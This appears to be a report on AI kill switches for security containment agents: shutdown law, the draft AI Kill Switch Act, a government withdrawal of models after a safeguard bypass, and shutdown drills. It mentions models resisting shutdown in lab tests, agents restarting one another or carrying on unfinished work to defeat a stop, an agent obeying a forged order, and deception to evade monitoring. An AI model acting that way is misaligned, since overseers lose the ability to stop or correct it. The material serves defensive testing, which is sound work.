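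Advocates of shutdown acknowledge its limits. Feldgoise and colleagues define a kill switch as a way to shut down processes that people believe are contributing to harm already under way, so it comes too late to prevent the first damage. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, says there won't be "a single kill switch that can fix all our problems", but that emergency overrides at different layers can help with some of them. One of her reasons is that some AI systems run on computers outside American control, which is a much bigger problem for a government than for a company that wants to stop its own agent on its own network.

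How much a company should rely on prevention or on a kill switch depends mostly on how fast the harm happens. Only prevention can deal with a nine-second deletion. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so an earlier stop would have prevented a good deal of damage. A containment agent can cause both fast and slow harm, so it needs hard limits on irreversible actions and a kill switch for mistakes that spread. With those limits, the company also loses less of its defence when it switches the agent off, because it never relied on that one agent for everything.

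## What does the law require, and who outside can order a shutdown?

No AI law now in force in the European Union or the United States clearly requires an ordinary company to add a kill switch to its own containment agent. But a government can disable that agent by ordering the supplier to withdraw the model behind it, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

Laws on stopping automated systems impose three duties: to be able to stop a system, to stop it in certain circumstances, and to report afterwards. These duties often fall on different companies. A supplier may have to build the stop function, while its customer has to decide when to use it.

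| Rule | Duty | Whom it binds | Does it cover a company's containment agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to stop | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Stop, and tell the supplier and the authorities | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Usually not |
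| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Be able to block orders | Brokers with access to US markets | No, only trading |
| EU Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | Be able to cancel orders | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | No, only trading |
| California's SB 53 | Report | Developers of the largest AI models | No, though it may bind the model's supplier |

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to *high-risk* systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that kills the process partway through a firewall change might not meet that standard.

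Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do the job. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. This threshold is fairly low, since the organisation must act on a well-founded suspicion without waiting for proof.

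Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

Even then, the rules probably won't cover most containment agents. One high-risk use is as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water supply. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that category, which probably rules out an agent that only defends a power company against cyberattacks.

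The exclusion is limited because it appears in a recital, which guides the reading of the articles but isn't a rule in itself, and because it deals with only one high-risk category. An agent that isolates infected computers and also closes valves when it detects a leak is no longer solely a cybersecurity tool. A tool that monitors employees for signs of data theft may still be high-risk, because the Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A company should therefore check each function of a tool, and check again when an update adds one.

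#### Serious incidents

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is *serious* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the results below. Article 73 sets the deadline for the supplier's report, counted from when the supplier learns of the incident.

| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
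| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

The supplier must report sooner if it has established that the system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Wiping an agent's memory before then might break that rule, though suspending the agent shouldn't.

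If the hospital's containment agent isolated the relay for the heart monitors and a patient died, the death would fit the definition of a serious incident, but the agent's supplier would have no duty to report it under Article 73 unless the agent was high-risk. The hospital would probably still have to report the outage under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. That older duty is likely to matter to a security team sooner than anything in the AI Act.

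National regulators in Europe can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine a supplier that refuses. A company whose own tool isn't high-risk could still lose the model the tool runs on.

### What traders already have to do

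Financial regulators have required emergency controls on automated trading for years. The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, under which Knight Capital paid its penalty, dates from 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors or duplicates, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. These controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for other registered brokers. The broker must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

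The EU rule comes closer to requiring a kill switch. Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have access to this *kill functionality* or to be able at all times to reach someone who does.

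Much of this would suit AI security tools. Knowing which algorithm sent an order serves the same purpose as giving each agent its own identity, and requiring someone to be reachable would prevent a shutdown from being delayed over a weekend. If companies applied the SEC's idea of exclusive control to agents, they would not leave the only working kill switch with a supplier.

Cancellation is harder to apply to AI agents. An unexecuted order is held at a known exchange, which can confirm the cancellation, but some services can't list the work an agent has left with them. The risks also differ, because cancelling orders can leave a firm with a risky market position, while cancelling a security agent's work could let an intruder into the building.

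Neither rule covers a bank's containment agent, but the agent could interfere with the bank's compliance. If it isolated the machine that sends order cancellations, the bank would lose its kill functionality while its orders were still in the market. That machine belongs on the list of machines that the agent may not isolate without a person's approval.

### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

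The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and model theft or tampering that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A containment agent that wrongly locks out a whole company would not be covered unless somebody got hurt. The law also doesn't require a kill switch.

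Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. An opinion article in Gulf News reports that in 2026 he issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, and on independent checks of whether the shutoffs work. The recommendations would not be binding, so the order does not yet give companies any new duties.

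### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of the bills in Congress, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would create the most direct power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on 23 July. By 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. The details below come from a 13 July draft that Lieu's office posted.

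| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those whose development used computing worth more than $100 million |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
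| Who may order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| When? | After determining that a *covered incident* has occurred |
| How can the company object? | It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders |

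A covered incident can be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, or a system hiding its actions from a monitor. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Only the unintended-conduct category requires a minimum level of harm, so an agent that hid a single command could in theory justify an order, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

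A company that uses a containment agent only on its own network would have no duties under the bill, because it doesn't offer the agent to anyone else. A large security vendor might have duties even if it built its product on another company's model, since the draft includes operators of systems that incorporate a covered model. A shutdown order would affect customers indirectly, when the model behind their agent stopped responding.

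The draft's safeguards are slow. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, and the request fails if the Secretary hasn't answered within five days. A company that uses the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week without getting an answer, though the draft doesn't appear to stop it from going to court earlier. The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, a gap that Perez also found in other AI rules.

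Customers would get some protection. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An order could still require a full shutdown, and the company would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable".

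#### Would it have applied in July?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers only incidents that happen outside "structured testing", and the intrusion began during a test of an unreleased model.

The exemption may not have applied. The draft defines "red-teaming" as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that reach the internet have arguably left that environment. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption still applied. Congress could settle this by ending the exemption once a system affects anyone outside the test.

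#### For and against

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so their makers need a way to stop them and the government needs clear authority to order it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this authority as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft bill is narrower because it allows an emergency order only after an incident. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that customers now have to trust suppliers' assurances, and that a legal requirement would give them controls they could check.

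Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the main critic quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and thinks misuse is more likely. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better.

He is probably right about speed in many cases, since three parts of the government would have to confer about an incident that had already happened. But the duty to maintain a shutdown function could help a company stop its own system before any official calls. Whether the baseline turns out to be low depends on the rules, which the department would have 90 days to write.

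Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that a kill switch used too aggressively, or without clear standards, could disrupt customers' work overnight. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, so anyone who wanted to shut it all down would first have to find it. The bill applies only to what the covered companies operate, so copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines would keep running.

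### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

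Paul's question is fair to ask about an open-ended mandate. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 largely resolve it, because few medical software companies earn $500 million from a covered model. A small prescription tool built on such a model would still stop working if the model were shut down.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant of these bills to a company's own agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September. It would direct the US standards agency NIST to write guidance on keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The guidance would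 not bind other companies. The bill's supporters include Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell internet naming services and have a commercial interest in agents using those services for identification. Still, the guidance would help companies that can't tell which agent to stop.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could issue such an order before any harm occurs. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, but one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

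### The order of 12 June

The US government didn't need any of these bills to remove Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the models' safeguards and reached restricted cyber capabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

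The deadline passed with the models still available. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that a written directive signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. Anthropic had not complied with the call, which suggests that it treated only the written directive as binding.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the directive. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the government could restrict access even for people in California. The directive barred access by "any foreign national", in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls the directive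 the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone. A network address shows roughly where a request comes from but not the sender's citizenship, and a business customer's software may pass on requests from thousands of people Anthropic has never dealt with.

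#### Two accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass and that the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

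Anthropic says it had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. It described the bypass as narrow and said other companies' models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was not a party to the dispute but was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, said the researchers had mostly asked what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the response "way out of line".

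The accounts agree that the government wanted the models withdrawn before it had issued a written order, and that Anthropic didn't withdraw them. They differ on how dangerous the bypass was and how much warning Anthropic had. eWeek reports that the National Security Agency confirmed the safeguards could be removed. Anthropic claims that removing them gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and the finding and the claim could both be true.

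H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorised this order. Researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. The bill also wouldn't prevent a repeat, since it leaves export controls in place. An administration official told Axios that future models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, so suppliers may face fewer sudden withdrawals and more delayed launches.

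### What a contract can settle

A contract can't let a supplier disobey a lawful order, but it can specify what the supplier tells its customers, what else the supplier may switch off, and what records customers get afterwards. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to cover some of this. Their contracts with technology suppliers must set out termination rights and notice periods, and suppliers must help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Companies in other industries can ask for the same terms, though small customers may not get them.

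The customer should ask for a notice clause that requires a call to its on-duty security staff at the moment of suspension, since advance warning may be impossible, as it was on 12 June. The caller should say which services have stopped, whether any credentials may have been stolen and how long the outage may last. In its first message to Drift customers, Salesloft asked them to reconnect but did not mention a theft. A clause like this would have made that omission harder.

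A supplier will want the right to suspend service for security or legal reasons. The customer can ask the supplier to suspend only the affected account or feature where the law allows, and to offer an older model in the meantime. The customer also needs the right to stop the tool at any time without penalty, and a promise that the supplier won't restart it without the customer's consent. The contract can specify who pays for a long suspension and after how many days the customer may end it.

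A hospital that must send its first warning within 24 hours can't wait two weeks for its supplier's logs. The contract should set a deadline for the supplier to provide the first facts, perhaps 12 hours, and require it to preserve the agent's instructions, tool requests and stop times. Some companies, for good privacy reasons, ask AI suppliers to keep none of their data. Those companies should store these records themselves, somewhere the agent can't reach, because the supplier will have nothing to hand over after an incident.

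## How is a shutdown tested?

A shutdown procedure can seem complete as written and still fail when first used. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of a desktop harness that Joshi built. When a person pressed Stop, the harness immediately reported "aborted", but in all three trials the command kept running until it finished. The harness had passed a test of the rule that nothing new starts after a stop, and it did not break that rule here because the command was already running.

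A useful test checks whether any work is still running after the shutdown, because a confirmation alone doesn't prove that the work has stopped. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, similarly counts an emergency stop only if "halting actually stops the ongoing work".

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Talk through an invented incident | Whether people know who decides and whom to call | Whether any of the software works |
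| Technical test on a copy | Stop an agent in a separate environment built like the real one | Whether the stop reaches scripts, sub-agents and queued jobs | How people behave, and anything the copy lacks |
| Live drill | Stop the real agent at an agreed time | Whether the stop, the revocation and the fallback work on real services | How long people take when they aren't expecting it |
| Unannounced drill | Stop the real agent without warning the staff on duty | Whether the alert reaches somebody, and how long they take to decide | An attacker who interferes with the response |

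A discussion exercise takes little time. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. Such exercises are good at exposing disagreements. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. A security team could split similarly, with those who suspect an intruder wanting to keep the agent running while others want to stop it. It is much better to discover this in an exercise than during an incident.

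A team can repeat a test on a copy hundreds of times and break things without hurting anyone. Joshi mostly used a *scripted provider*, a program that stands in for the model and returns prewritten replies. This makes the test repeatable, which may not be possible with a real model. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard for investigators to reproduce. A copy's main weakness is that it tends to be tidier than the original. It probably won't contain a forgotten scheduled job or a supplier's service that keeps accepting old tokens.

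Live drills can do damage, so the agent should first pass the shutdown test on a copy of the system. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to attack their own controls before deployment, using both people and AI. The agencies would allow AI attackers only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems, so many live drills couldn't use them.

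The training organisation SANS asks security teams whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. Teams can find out only by running an unannounced drill. After several drills, however, staff may mistake a real intrusion for another drill. Somebody outside the shift should therefore know about the drill, watch for real alerts and be able to call off the drill. Staff should treat every alert as real until that person tells them otherwise.

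### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop when ordered. To make sure, an organisation would run a *stand-down drill*, in which it orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access systems and are no longer doing anything.

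The first check covers the revocation of the agents' authority and the second covers the end of their work, so a company needs both.

The article says agents must go through the shutdown drill as a team, and cites the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July. A team can defeat a stop that works on each member alone. Suppose a triage agent and a containment agent each restart the other whenever it stops responding. If the company tests each one with the other switched off, both stay stopped and pass. In normal use, whichever one the officer stops comes back within a minute. Agents that share a memory can also take up one another's unfinished work, much as the surviving agents did in July after the coordinators disappeared.

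Testing only whether all the agents stop together doesn't show whether responders can stop one and leave the others working. The whole fleet might stop, for example, because somebody closed the gateway that all the agents use. A company with ten agents could stop 1,023 different combinations of them, which is far too many to test. It could reasonably test each agent alone, all ten at once, and every group that shares a credential, a memory or a restart rule.

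In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a more detailed drill for an agent at a broadband company. An employee asks the agent to make several harmless simulated changes while a notice to a supplier is pending and an account update waits in a queue. The company withdraws permission halfway through. It then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked, the sub-tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

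### A full drill for a containment agent

The drill below, which uses invented figures, does much the same for an agent that can isolate machines. It runs on the live system at 10:00 on a weekday, with 40 test laptops that no employee needs. Observers from outside the security team prepare the drill and keep a sealed list of the work they planted.

1. Set the scenario. A planted email has apparently persuaded the agent to isolate a payroll server, which is really a dummy. The observers isolate the dummy themselves using the agent's account, because the agent might ignore the email and leave the responders with nothing to do.
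2. Start the work. The agent is isolating the test laptops, one every 15 seconds. One sub-agent is searching a test mailbox, and it has started another, which has copied the mailbox to a second machine and is searching the copy. A script on a test server changes a file every second without consulting the agent. A job to isolate one more laptop is due at 10:30.
3. Release the alert. The observers say nothing more, and the analyst on duty has to decide whether to order a lockdown. The analyst uses the ordinary stop control, with no special button for the drill.
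4. Try the old tokens. The observers gave the agent fresh tokens just before the drill and kept copies. From the moment of the order they send a harmless request to each service every ten seconds, and they also try to renew the tokens. They send the requests from an address that the services normally accept, since a service that refuses a strange address would make the revocation look successful. They keep going until the tokens should have expired, in case a service refuses one request and accepts the next.
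5. Search for surviving work. The responders write down everything they have found and stopped, and the observers compare this with the sealed list. Nobody declares the drill over before 10:30, when the queued job is due.
6. Switch to the fallback. Fixed rules and analysts take over. The observers raise three test alerts, one of them about a stolen administrator password, and time how long people take to contain each one.
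7. Restart the agent. Two people check the restart conditions, and the agent returns in read-only mode with new credentials. The observers try the old tokens again, because restoring an old configuration can restore old access with it. They then destroy their copies.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says that the three US agencies recommend a similar check after a real incident. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The replay should use the agent's recorded actions, since a fresh run may go differently.

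*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to test how an agent responds to a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, so passing a drill must not depend on the agent's cooperation. On the copy, the team can replace the model with a script that ignores every request to stop and keeps requesting more actions. If the controls halt that script, they work without the model's cooperation, at least for the actions tested.

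The test also can't rely on the agent's account of the shutdown. Lu proposes a separate verifier whose criteria and records neither the agents nor the shutdown software can reach, so a kill switch's own dashboard is not enough. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga recommends using the logs of the systems that receive the agent's requests, and would treat the agent's own account as "just a claim, not evidence". In the drill, the mail server's log should show when it last accepted a token, whatever the agent or the control panel reports.

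### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Result in the example | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | From the alert to the order | 4 minutes | Staff knew about the drill |
| Time to last action | From the order to the last thing done by the agent or anything it started | 46 minutes | An idle agent seems to stop instantly |
| Time to last accepted token | From the order to the last request that any service accepts | 5 minutes 30 seconds, at the mail server | An old token may expire by itself |
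| Surviving jobs | Planted jobs that the responders missed | 1 of 5 | The count leaves out jobs that nobody planted |
| Harm to unrelated systems | Other work that the shutdown interrupted | One reporting agent off for 20 minutes | A quiet hour hides the harm |

The drill failed, but a report that measured only the agent would have shown a success, because the agent isolated its last laptop within 15 seconds of the order. The responders missed the second sub-agent, which needed no token to search its copy of the mailbox, and the observers had to end it themselves at 10:50. The reporting agent lost its access because it shared a credential with the containment agent.

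The company should set its limits before the drill, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, suggests judging a stop by whether it works "within the time the mission requires". At four laptops a minute, a two-minute limit would allow eight wrong isolations after the order to stop. That might be tolerable for office laptops, but even one wrong isolation could be too many on a hospital ward.

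Searching for work that survived the shutdown may well take the longest. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that the security software vendor Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before.

These measures all leave out the time before the alert, which can be most of the exposure in a real incident. Observers can measure it by having the test agent do something harmless but forbidden and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

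### Faults to inject

A drill in which everything except the agent works properly is too easy. The observers should sometimes break part of the response as well.

| Fault | How to inject it safely | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The usual decision-maker is absent | The incident commander agrees beforehand not to answer | The analyst acts alone where the rules allow it, or once the time limit for an answer has passed |
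| The identity service is down | Block it for the responders' accounts only | Responders use the emergency credential, and the gateway refuses the agent's requests although nobody can revoke its tokens |
| The monitor is silent | Cut off its record of the test agent's actions | The silence raises an alert, and the agent drops to read-only mode |
| The supplier is unreachable | Block its control panel and tell staff that nobody answers the phone | The company stops the agent with its own controls |
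| Somebody forges a stop order | Send the agent a message under its owner's name from another account | The agent keeps working and passes the message to the analyst |

A silent monitor is probably the most dangerous of these faults, because a team that receives no alerts may assume nothing is wrong. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies' practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. The practices also suggest canaries, decoys that only an agent outside its permitted area should touch. Leaving one for the test agent while the monitor is off would show whether the team has another way to detect the agent.

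A supplier's model may be reachable and still refuse to help, as commercial models did during the Hugging Face intrusion. SANS asks teams whether, in that situation, they could switch to computing capacity they control without going through a purchasing process. Observers can test this in a drill by blocking the usual model and giving the team evidence to analyse.

Observers need to score the forged order differently from the rest, because a containment agent that anybody can switch off by message has failed, however quickly it stops. A drill that only measured whether the agent stopped would give full marks to one that obeyed an impostor, as the agent in the Discord experiment did. Perez treats obeying too readily as the converse of refusing to stop.

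Early drills should contain one fault each, so that observers can tell what caused a delay. Later ones should combine faults that would occur together in a real emergency. For example, an identity outage may lock out the incident commander and stop the monitor from signing in.

OpenAI recommends response drills before an organisation gives an agent broad autonomy. One of the two situations it says to include is a compromised capability. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector make changes, so observers could stage such an update on a test connector and see whether responders disable the connector without stopping everything else.

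The other is an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Observers could give the agent made-up customer records and tell it to send them to an outside address that the company secretly owns. OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. Because the company owns the address, the observers can see whether the records arrived and check the responders' conclusion.

### What a clean record proves

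Suppose a company has run *n* drills without a failure. If the shutdown really fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Clean drills | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
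| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 25 years |

A shutdown that fails about one time in five could still pass every monthly drill for a year. One that fails one time in ten has a 28 per cent chance of passing all twelve.

Even these bounds are too favourable unless the drills are independent and representative. Independence means that one result doesn't help predict the next. Real drills usually use the same staff, script and network. If the script doesn't check for a certain kind of scheduled job, all twelve drills will miss it and provide little more evidence than one drill would.

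Drills are representative if they match the mix of conditions in real emergencies, but most take place in office hours, with all other systems working and staff expecting them. Suppose a shutdown always works when the identity service is up and always fails when it is down. Twelve successful drills with the service up would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 22 per cent. If the service is down in a quarter of real emergencies, the true rate is 25 per cent. An intruder who discovers this weakness could raise the rate further by taking the service down deliberately.

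The count also goes out of date, because drills run before a failure was repaired tested a version that no longer exists. Lu says changes to the relevant configuration require renewed checking. A company that updates its agent as often as it drills may therefore have only one result for the current version. Results from before a minor update are still some evidence, but the formula doesn't show how much weight to give them.

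A company can easily run many automated tests on a copy of the system. It could run 299 stops overnight, during different jobs and at different moments, and get a fairly useful bound on the failure rate of the software in that copy. These tests would not measure whether the analyst wakes up. Live and unannounced drills are too few to show that people rarely fail, so they are mainly useful for finding faults to fix.

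### How many organisations test

Few rules require a company to test the shutdown of an AI security tool. The US market access rule requires brokers to review their trading controls regularly but doesn't prescribe a drill. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. Neither law singles out AI agents, but a bank could include its containment agent in the tests it already has to run.

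*AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), by Kiteworks, which sells data security software, reports that 79 per cent of respondents lacked a tested AI kill switch. The company surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in North America, Europe and the Middle East in the second quarter of 2026.

That figure needs careful interpretation because not every organisation has an agent to stop. According to Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), 64 per cent had AI in production and 30 per cent had formally deployed a kill switch. If these percentages all refer to the same organisations, and everyone with a tested switch uses AI in production, then about a third of those using AI have a tested switch. On similar assumptions, roughly three in ten organisations that have deployed a switch have never tested it. "Tested" could mean anything from a single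 trial on a copy to regular live drills.

Kiteworks had forecast that about 60 per cent of organisations would lack a tested switch. The reported figure was higher, which Kiteworks presents as a widening gap, but this shows only that the forecast was too optimistic. Kiteworks would need answers to the same question from two different years to show that organisations got worse.

After stopping an agent, staff also have to undo what it did, and testing of this step is patchy. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of more than 800 business decision-makers in nine countries, all from organisations that run agents in live environments. Only 30 per cent had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's changes, and 43 per cent said their recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Rubrik, which sells recovery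 software, supported the research.
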